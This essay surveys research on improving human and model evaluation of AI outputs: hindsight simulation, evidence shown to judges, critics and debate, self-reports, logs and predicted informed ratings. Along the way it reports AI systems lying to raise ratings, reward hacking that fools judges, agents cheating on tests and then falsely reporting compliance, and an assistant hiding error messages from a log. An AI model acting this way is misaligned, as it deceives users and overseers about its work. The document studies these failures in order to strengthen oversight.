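Defenders of the standard can instead rely on the two approval questions from the previous section, one asked in advance about the methods and one asked afterwards about the output. An audience can answer yes to both and still find the trick dull once they know how it works.

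Once people have approved the methods a system may use, their immediate ratings become useful again for ranking its outputs. Suppose people who like magic approve in advance of sleight of hand but not of stooges. Among tricks that use only sleight of hand, the one that amazes them most is probably the best, so a developer can rank those tricks by immediate ratings. Advance approval alone can't rank them, because it applies equally to a brilliant trick and a clumsy one.

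Training on those ratings would still push the system towards the edge of what people had approved. Someone might agree to jokes with invented characters, expecting talking dogs and unlucky priests. The system might then learn that invented rumours about the listener's real neighbours get bigger laughs. The listener never considered such rumours when agreeing, and it is unclear whether they count as jokes with invented characters. Asking the listener afterwards can catch this if the listener is told that the neighbour is real and the rumour is invented.

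People's advance preferences can also differ from their later ratings. Across Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose a human to comfort them between 57% and 62% of the time, although they rated the AI's replies higher when they received them. They may have misjudged how the AI's replies would make them feel, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the first three studies people made 16 or 20 choices and read a reply after each one, so they had chances to learn how the replies felt. They may also have wanted something that the rating questions didn't measure, such as another person's attention. Choosing a human more often doesn't mean that they disapproved of the AI.

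Asking people afterwards avoids mistaken forecasts, but it doesn't remove prejudice. The question closest to approval in Todasco and Cesare's experiment was whether readers would recommend the story. Readers with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, but their attitude made no such difference for stories labelled as human-written. People answering an approval question may be giving their opinion of AI in general as well as of the story. Asking about specific facts might reduce this, for example whether they mind that the system wrote the story in four seconds.

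Advance approval works well for magic because the audience can remember it throughout the show and still enjoy the tricks. The patients taking open-label placebos were in a similar position. Comforting lies are different. A man might agree in advance that an AI system should reassure him about his health whether or not the reassurance is true. For the reassurance to work, he has to forget that agreement or stop believing it applies. The developer also can't ask him afterwards whether he approves of a particular lie without telling him it was one, which takes the comfort away.

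## Does waiting until the consequences are known give a better rating?

A hindsight rating is one that a person gives after learning the consequences of acting on an output. For example, a man whom an AI system falsely reassured about a lump may discover the truth without being told, because the lump keeps growing. If he then rated the reassurance again, that would be a hindsight rating. Waiting for consequences is slow, and in his case dangerous, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposed simulating them. In this method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model predicts what the user will do after reading the output and what will happen as a result. A rater sees the predicted outcome and then scores the output, and training uses that score.

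### How false hopes earn reward

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. The shop's chatbot knows only that the cheapest set has a 20% chance of being 8K. To the shopper, an 8K set is worth 1, a set without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.) If the chatbot says the set is definitely 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure that it is and buys it. If the chatbot says the listing doesn't give the resolution, the shopper buys nothing.

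A shopper who rates the chatbot immediately can only base the rating on what they expect to happen. Their expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 after the lie and 0 after the honest answer. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value, and training on it rewards the lie.

The hindsight value replaces the shopper's beliefs with the system's own model of the world, which puts the chance of 8K at 20%. The lie now scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The honest answer still scores 0, so training rewards honesty. In simplified notation, both values are

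E[*U*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the user goes on to do, and *U* is how much the user benefits. For the foresight value, *s* comes from the user's beliefs after the conversation. For the hindsight value, it comes from the world model.

The chatbot's message can change *a* in both the foresight and hindsight values, which is fine because advice is supposed to affect what people do. But it can change *s* only in the foresight value, by changing what the user believes. Hindsight removes that source of reward as long as developers keep the message out of the world model's input. Otherwise, the model might predict a happy customer based on the chatbot's claim about 8K.

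The world model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. If it wrongly put the chance of 8K at 40%, the lie would score −0.2 and still lose. At 60% the lie would score 0.2 and win, so a large enough error can teach the chatbot to give bad advice. But the chatbot can't raise the world model's estimate by rewording its message, as it can the shopper's confidence.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If each step's benefit lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after *N* steps changes the comparison between two systems by at most

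γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the error bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It shrinks because the formula gives later consequences less weight. This weighting seems fine for a television, but less so for advice about leaving a marriage, where the most important effects may come years later.

### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, each customer chose among three products of the same kind and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Customers had to ask the chatbot about the products' features. It had a list of eight for each product, with some left unspecified.

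The researchers measured true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared conversations at two shops and said which service was more satisfactory, either straight after deciding what to buy or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. Results for one of them, Llama-2-7B, were as follows, with satisfaction converted to the same −1 to 1 scale:

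| Trained on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, with the large model simulating outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, with the chatbot's own model simulating outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, it said that two of three televisions had 8K when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none had it. In the last row, the small model predicted outcomes less accurately and utility was still positive, which supports the claim that an imperfect simulator is enough.

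These figures come from training in which the chatbot kept writing new responses for a reward model to score. When the researchers trained it directly on a fixed set of comparisons, immediate ratings lowered utility to −0.51 rather than −0.71. A likely reason is that a chatbot that keeps trying new responses has more chances to find claims that please the rater.

### Two hundred people

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of these scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers the models had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret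 rate from these choices.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that compared the two chatbots by first ratings would have seen the misleading one score 0.05 higher. First ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not significantly for the other. Training on hindsight ratings may therefore make first ratings more useful afterwards, because customers' first impressions are more often right when the chatbot isn't misleading them.

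The shopping was pretend, though. The researchers assigned the requirements, and no participant had to live with a disappointing television. Half the participants finished within five minutes, so the second rating, of "long-term" satisfaction, came only minutes after the first.

All the ratings used in training came from a language model. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. That is reassuring for a task where a product either has 8K or doesn't, but a majority vote hides disagreement, and people would disagree more about whether advice on a friendship had worked out. The chatbots were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve with capability, because better models predict outcomes better,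 but a more capable chatbot might also find ways to mislead that a simulated outcome doesn't expose.

### Real consequences

Sharma and colleagues looked for real consequences in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Anthropic puts the figure at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development.

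Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer. The researchers found them for beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found none for value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to say so.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings described earlier come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users gave a thumbs-up 79.8% of the time. The thumbs-up rate was higher in conversations that could distort users' judgement and lower in those where users seemed to have acted on the output. Many users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives regretted it immediately, and one common complaint was "it wasn't me".

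This resembles the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study, but the evidence is weaker because it compares different conversations instead of having people rate the same conversation before and after acting on it.

Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above the baseline, even though some had suffered serious consequences. People will correct a rating because of an outcome only if they connect the outcome with the output, and a false belief can keep them from making that connection.

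A reward model can't learn about consequences from ratings that don't reflect them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model and used Claude Opus 4.5 to flag responses as disempowering, meaning that they took over the user's judgement. The reward model barely changed the share of flagged responses, whereas artificial scorers built to always avoid or always choose flagged responses did change it.

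The examples show how hard it is to judge advice without knowing what happened next. In one, a divorcing father asks what to do tonight about his daughter, who has thrown her homework on the floor and is crying in her room. One reply advises him to comfort her and forget the homework for the evening. The other also advises comforting her, but adds that the homework still needs doing and ends with a question about what feels truer to him. The grader flagged the first reply as disempowering, but the reward model scored it higher, at 1.852 to 1.226. The father had asked for a direct answer, and if the evening went well he might endorse the first reply the next day. Sharma and colleagues concede that their grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

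### Collecting hindsight ratings from people

Developers could also ask real users for a second rating later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension asked them to rate a chatbot conversation at the time, and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those (*p* = 0.045).

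With eight people and five qualities tested, this is only weak evidence. Most of the conversations were about homework, and opening an email doesn't show that someone acted on the advice. The participants' reasons for changing their minds are more informative. One confidently repeated the chatbot's answer about a workplace policy to colleagues, and learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another noticed, after answering the same survey questions repeatedly, that the chatbot was too affirming, and decided not to take all its feedback seriously. This second participant learned something about how the chatbot produces its answers without any outcome revealing it.

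A single conversation giving personal advice may have consequences too small to measure. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

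If a trial that size can't distinguish the effects of advice from those of a chat about hobbies, a developer will struggle to compare two pieces of advice by their effect on well-being. Asking whether people regret following a particular suggestion might work better, since well-being depends on so much else. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer a mode trained on delayed outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards goals. They acknowledge that these signals are sparse and noisy, so training tends to drift towards more plentiful ones, such as engagement. It is also hard to trace an outcome to a particular reply. If someone's marriage improves over a month in which they sent a chatbot 200 messages, nobody knows which reply helped, or whether any did.

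### Learning the outcome and learning the method

Hindsight training failed in one of Liang and colleagues' examples. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines, at $950 and $770, had them, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't show whether it did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that the $950 machine was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and the racks did adjust, so the outcome gave no reason to complain. But the customer never heard about the $770 machine, and true utility was 0.81 instead of 1.

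The rater in that experiment learned only how the chosen product turned out. Liang and colleagues also tried what they call oracle hindsight, which gives the rater all the information and would have revealed the cheaper machine. But the rater would then learn what the chatbot left out as well as how the purchase turned out.

A hindsight rating can be written as

*r*(output, outcome),

while the informed rating is *r*(output, production facts, omissions). The two overlap more than the formulas suggest. If a system can predict that a purchase will disappoint the customer and doesn't say so, the prediction is itself an omission. Showing the rater a simulated outcome discloses it.

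A real outcome can also depend on luck, which the system couldn't have known about. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund's fees meant it paid less whatever the market did. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one was 29.3 percentage points lower than among people who received no advice.

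Suppose fees take 12% of the money in the better fund and 24% in the worse one, and someone invests $1,000. If the market rises by 50%, the worse fund returns $1,140, and its owner may be grateful for the advice to buy it, even though the better fund would have returned $180 more. If the market falls by 20%, the better fund returns $704, and its owner may regret taking good advice. Simulation has an advantage here because it can show a rater both funds in the same market, or their average returns over many markets. Outcomes drawn from the system's own predictions also come close to meeting Christiano's rule that the evaluator should know everything the AI knows and nothing more.

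Knowing how an output was produced isn't always enough either. In another version of the experiment, investors learned that a bank with a financial interest in their choice provided the chatbot, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. They knew a reason to distrust the advice but still had to work out which fund was worse, which they could have learned by comparing the final payouts.

Hindsight helps least with judging the methods an output uses to please or persuade. Suppose the donor who received the letter about an invented girl sends $50, and the charity uses it to help house a real family. Every consequence the donor sees is good, so the hindsight rating stays at 9, while the informed rating is 1. A simulation would lower the score only if it included the donor finding out. If the chance of that is 2%, the donor will be satisfied in about 98 of 100 simulated futures. Training on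 hindsight would therefore discourage clumsy inventions more than careful ones, because people are more likely to discover the clumsy ones.

A poem may have no later outcome to simulate. In Liang and colleagues' formula, utility depends on the state of the world and on what the user does, so a poem that moves its reader but changes nothing else has no utility. A developer could still ask for a rating, but with no later events to show the rater, *N* is 0 and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

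A developer can still learn something about experiential outputs by waiting. A joke that people enjoyed at a party may seem cruel to them the next morning, and a consoling message may still be helping a week later. But a reader may love a poem for a year without ever learning that the system copied it.

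## What should the evaluator be shown, and who should supply it?

A reader who never learns that a system copied a poem will keep rating the poem highly, and training on that rating will produce more copied poems. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general case, in which RLHF relies on people who see only part of what a system did. In their model, an evaluator forms a belief about the unseen part and rates the output at its expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

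Suppose a system writes wedding speeches from messages sent in by the guests, and the evaluator reads the speeches but not the messages. A moving story is worth 8 if it is true and 0 if the system invented it. A dull true story is worth 4, and the evaluator believes it because nobody would bother to invent it. The evaluator thinks a moving story has a 60% chance of being true, and so rates it 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. (The numbers are invented.)

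For one couple, the messages contain only a dull story. Telling it gets a rating of 4 and inventing a moving one gets 4.8, so training rewards the invention. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the system raises its rating by making the evaluator overestimate the output.

For another couple, the messages contain a moving story. If the system tells it plainly, the evaluator rates the speech only 4.8. If the system also reads out the messages that prove the story, the speech drags and its real value falls to 6. But the evaluator can now see that the story is true and rates the speech 6, so training rewards the worse speech. This is overjustification, in which the system corrects an underestimate in a way that does more harm than good.

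Changing how much the evaluator trusts the system doesn't solve both problems. If the evaluator thinks a moving story has more than a 75% chance of being true, the system tells the second couple's story plainly but still invents one for the first. Below 50%, the system stops inventing but still pads the second speech with proof. Between 50% and 75%, it invents a story for the first couple and pads the second speech.

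Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. If what the evaluator sees doesn't depend on chance, behaviour that looks best but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it.

A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could try to correct for it. This correction found the right action in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one. It can fail because a rating may mix cases that the evaluator can't tell apart. The 4.8 above could come from someone who values a true story at 8 and an invented one at 0, or from someone who values them at 6 and 3 and so minds invention much less. To find out which, the developer has to tell the evaluator whether the story is true.

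### What a judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much extra information helps when the evaluator is a language model. They kept each judge and its instructions the same and varied only the material it saw. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

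On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing documents.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, then gave a careful-sounding reply that they didn't contain enough information to say. In three attempts, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

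A judge shown only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) it had with the full source. However, its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Showing the full source with numbered sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints to 2.88.

Some material made judging worse. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 when it saw the original article, but fell to 0.618 when it also saw a good summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated true sentences as errors because the human summary left them out. A model answer did help on questions with only one right answer.

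They also tested what happens when a system acts on the judge's feedback. Models wrote responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit, and then revised them once. A program counted how many requirements the responses met:

| Feedback before revising | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| First draft, before any feedback | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
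| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A program's list of the actual failures | 90% |

After feedback from the uninformed judge, the models met 90 requirements they had previously missed but broke 331 they had previously met. This judge was an extreme case because it hadn't been shown the user's request. But feedback from a judge that saw the request without its specific requirements still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. On factual questions, feedback from a judge without the source also made answers worse than the first drafts, though simply telling the models to revise did about as much damage. On arithmetic, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

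Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so when the paper appeared, outsiders could not confirm when the predictions had been made. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set. The large effect of seeing the source is better supported than their theory of why it varies.

### When an account of the process changes the verdict

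A source document gives the judge evidence about an answer, but a description of how the system reached the answer may affect the verdict without providing any evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the judge could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

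The researchers varied whether the reviews named the restaurant they described, and what account of the assistant's work came with each recommendation. Some recommendations had no account, some had a four-step summary, and others had a longer walkthrough of every requirement. The most elaborate version also claimed that the assistant had double-checked one requirement. The researchers wrote the accounts from templates, so the accounts added no evidence about the restaurants.

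Judges caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations without an account and 100% with the most elaborate one, but confident accounts made some judges wrongly reject more good recommendations. The most affected, a Qwen model, wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Its confidence was about as high when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The false rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

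These rates of wrongful rejection were high partly because the reviews didn't name their restaurants. Adding the names cut the Qwen model's wrongful rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But even with the names, longer accounts led to more wrongful rejections in three of the five judges. These judges often treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

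If people react similarly, a long disclosure could lower a poem's informed rating even if nothing in the disclosure was objectionable. Chen and colleagues used no human judges, so this is only a possibility. A developer could check for it with the uninformative disclosure suggested earlier, matched in length and detail to the real one.

Both experiments concern factual tasks, and an evaluator can't mark a joke correct the way they can mark a restaurant affordable. The basic limit should still apply to experiential outputs, because even a clever reader can't tell from a wedding speech alone whether its story happened. The trouble with model answers may apply too, since an evaluator who reads a condolence note next to one excellent alternative might mark the note down for every difference.

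The finding that 11% of the source is nearly enough is less likely to carry over, because selecting the sentences closest to an output's claims works well for finding contradictions but poorly for finding omissions. For example, if a fundraising letter never mentions overheads, it contains no claim that would lead to the relevant line in the charity's accounts.

### A critic or a debating opponent

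A second model can supply missing facts by looking for faults. In early work at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate critiques that people had written. People who read the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries and were also 50% more likely to find flaws that people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. But the models could apparently recognise some flaws that they did not describe, and the researchers found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap.

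Two years later, OpenAI's McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train LLMs to critique code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Debate rewards a critic for changing the verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model both to solve a mathematics problem, as the generator, and to argue that the solution was wrong, as the critic. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

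Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising during training while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

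The critic could fool the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers acknowledge that the limits also keep the critic from explaining subtle points.

A critic rewarded this way gets more reward whenever the rating falls, whether or not its complaint is fair. If the fundraising letter is honest, the critic might do best by making an ordinary expense sound sinister. But if the letter's writer can reply, the evaluator may at least see the same accounts described both ways, as 40 cents of each dollar going to overheads and as 60 cents going to the work.

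The critic can also leave out facts it has no access to. Kenton and colleagues' critic read the finished solution but not the generator's private reasoning. That works fairly well in mathematics, where a wrong step may be visible in the solution. But a critic without the charity's accounts could not know the overheads, however well it argued.

Debate can help human judges as well as models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI systems, but it did not improve when they questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements.

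A persuasive output is like that single advocate because the reader hears only one side, so the result is encouraging. But people who read the debate were still wrong about 42% of the time. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

These debates had a right answer, but a debate about whether a pep talk is good might not, and one debater could win just by being more skilful. It seems safer to have the debaters argue about facts of how the output was produced, such as whether the system invented a story, and let the evaluator decide whether to approve of it.

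An evaluator should also know that AI critics can raise concerns while missing the actual flaw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes models reviewing claims that contained a known flaw. In a sample of 100 reviews, one of the researchers found that 44 identified the flaw and 56 raised only other concerns. None said that the claim was fine. A donor therefore learns little from the mere fact that a critic complained.

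*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares people's and AI systems' comments on research papers. People supplied 80% of the criticisms about novelty or the paper as a whole, while AI systems concentrated on surface and technical errors. An AI critic with the same tendency might notice a misquoted line in a poem but miss that the poem is a weak imitation of a better one.

### Facts or verdicts?

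Even a well-informed critic can do harm by telling people what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied this as a practical step towards amplified oversight. People judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model.

The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

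The researchers then tried to improve people's verdicts on the difficult sentences. Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict helped when the model was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the model's search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0% with this evidence, 61.5% without). With this help, the combined accuracy of people and model reached 91.3%.

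One form of help was a one-round debate, in which people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The debate didn't improve their judgments. Carro and colleagues found otherwise, but their debates lasted three rounds, and their participants judged unfamiliar topics and couldn't search the web.

The best kind of help also changed as the raters gained practice. Their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then stopped making a measurable difference, and showing raters the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. A disclosure that helps new evaluators may need to change once they have rated hundreds of outputs.

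Another reason to give evaluators facts rather than verdicts applies to experiential outputs. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate about their own preferences. A model may be more accurate than a person about whether a date is wrong, so its verdict can sensibly replace theirs on that question. But if an evaluator disapproves of a consoling message only because a model's verdict was negative, the rating no longer shows what they would think once they knew the facts.

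### The system's own report

The system that wrote the output is an obvious source of facts about how it did so. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training models to follow their main answer with a "confession", a report on their own conduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that training scores the confession for honesty separately from the answer's performance, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Separate scoring avoids the trade-off between honesty and performance that a combined score creates.

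A grader who can't tell whether a denial is true has to reward true and false denials equally, so confessions are likely to be most reliable about misconduct that graders could verify during training.

Researchers have also trained self-reports by teaching models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more likely to admit hidden aims. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into a separate set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the model writes its answer and on for the report, so training them can't change how the model writes its answer.

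Without this training, asking a model for a report may produce very little. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave an OpenAI model 100 logs in which a database query had never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing results and fill in a form with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70 cases, the model wrote on the form that nothing remained open. All 30 forms that mentioned the missing results accompanied answers that did too, so a reader never learned anything new about the gap from the form.

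The model could recognise the problem. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any request had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs he tested. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the original task, without the form, also cut the share of answers that ignored the gap from 73% to 9%, though most answers still used the old data. Rocchia designed the form himself, and the model filled it in together with the answer, with no training or reward for doing so honestly. The result is therefore weak evidence about trained confessions. But it suggests asking a system "Did you use anything from this person's private messages?" instead of "Is there anything to disclose?", although specific questions reveal only what the developer thought to ask about.

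Self-reports are also less complete when there is more to admit. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares reports by AI agents on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. Agents that had not cheated mentioned the conflict in about 83% of their reports, compared with about 51% for agents that had cheated. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tested whether agents broke rules at work, one Gemma model committed 20 violations and falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of those cases. Two other models never did so, but they committed only 10 and 5 violations.

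A system may also be wrong about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. Direct self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, and the models tended to understate harmful conduct. Models can also err in the other direction. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for no more than 2.5%. If a system wrote an original poem but falsely said it was copied, the evaluator would mark down good work.

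### Records that the system doesn't write

Software around a model can record which files the model opened, what it searched for and which drafts it saved. The log's accuracy doesn't depend on rewarding honesty, because the software records events as they happen. A developer can check the model's report against the log. In Rocchia's experiment, for example, the log contained a request with no result, so a simple program could have detected the conflict with the claim that nothing remained open.

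The system may still be able to influence the log. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees a log of each command's output. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages before they reach the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. To prevent this, the log should be kept where the system can't edit it and should include the commands as well as their output.

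Even a log that nobody can edit leaves out what happened before it began. A model that memorised a poem during training can reproduce it without opening a file, so the log will look the same as if the model had written an original poem. Developers could search the training data for matching text, but they may miss a disguised copy. Kumar and colleagues tested a small program that checks whether each statement in a text follows from a source. It found as many errors as a large language model did in answers that stayed close to their sources. But when judging summaries, which paraphrase, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

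A log also omits the reasons for a system's actions. It might show that the system read a user's old messages before writing a joke, but not whether the system was looking for their sense of humour or for an insecurity to exploit. Developers can also save the system's written reasoning, but training pressure on that reasoning can make it a less faithful account of how the system reached its output.

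### Putting the three together

For the fundraising letters, a developer could start with the log, which would show that the system had opened the charity's accounts and that none of its files mentioned the grateful girl. The developer could then ask the system specific questions, such as whether everyone quoted in the letter exists, and check the answers against the files. A critic with the same files could look for omissions and would probably notice that the third letter never mentions overheads.

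To discourage unfair complaints, the developer could reward the critic only for points it supports with a quotation from the files. The donor would see the quotations without the critic's opinion of the letter, which is the form of evidence that worked best for Jain and colleagues' less practised raters. Each complaint would also come with a citation, as in Kumar and colleagues' most precise version. None of these experiments tested the whole combination.

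The rule about quotations can leave useful criticism unrewarded. Suppose the critic detects that the letter's rhythm may make readers less careful, because it is a version of the model that wrote the letter and has learned the same trick. The critic would get no reward for pointing this out, because no file mentions the trick.

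## Can a model learn to predict the informed verdict?

Briefing a donor in this way takes time. If studying the extracts from the accounts and rating the letter again takes 20 minutes, informed ratings for 10,000 letters would take more than 3,300 hours. A developer could instead brief evaluators on a small share of the outputs and train a model to predict what they would have said about the rest:

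1. Collect immediate ratings for a large number of outputs.
2. Pick some of those outputs at random, brief the same evaluators fully on how the system produced each one and what it left out, and ask for a second rating.
3. Train a predictor, first on the immediate ratings, which teach it people's general tastes, and then on the briefed ones.
4. Score new outputs with the predictor and train the system on those scores.
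5. Keep briefing evaluators on random samples of new outputs, compare their ratings with the predictions, and retrain the predictor.

This is close to the version of Christiano's proposal in which Arthur learns from whatever ratings Hugh enters, except that the outputs to be rated are chosen at random.

The predictor needs the briefing material as well as the output. Suppose briefed donors give a moving letter 6 out of 7 if the family in it is real and 1 if the system invented them, and the system invents the family in 20% of such letters. A predictor given only the letter can't distinguish the two cases, so its best guess is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 for both. Training on that score would not discourage invention. Giving the predictor the log and the charity's files takes less effort than briefing donors, because no person has to read them.

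### Correcting the average

Suppose the system writes 10,000 new outputs and the predictor gives them an average of 5.6 on a 7-point scale. The developer briefs evaluators on 400 of them, chosen at random and not used to train the predictor. Their informed ratings average 0.6 below the predictions for the same outputs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected mean is

5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0,

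with a standard error of

0.8 / √400 = 0.04.

So the average informed rating for all 10,000 is probably between 4.92 and 5.08, and finding this out took about 133 hours of briefing.

Averaging the 400 informed ratings without the predictor would give a less precise estimate, because ratings differ more from one another than from a decent prediction. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error would be 0.08, and reducing it to 0.04 would take 1,600 briefings. Even a predictor that is wrong by more than half a point on average avoids 1,200 of those briefings, because the developer can use the audit to measure the error and remove it.

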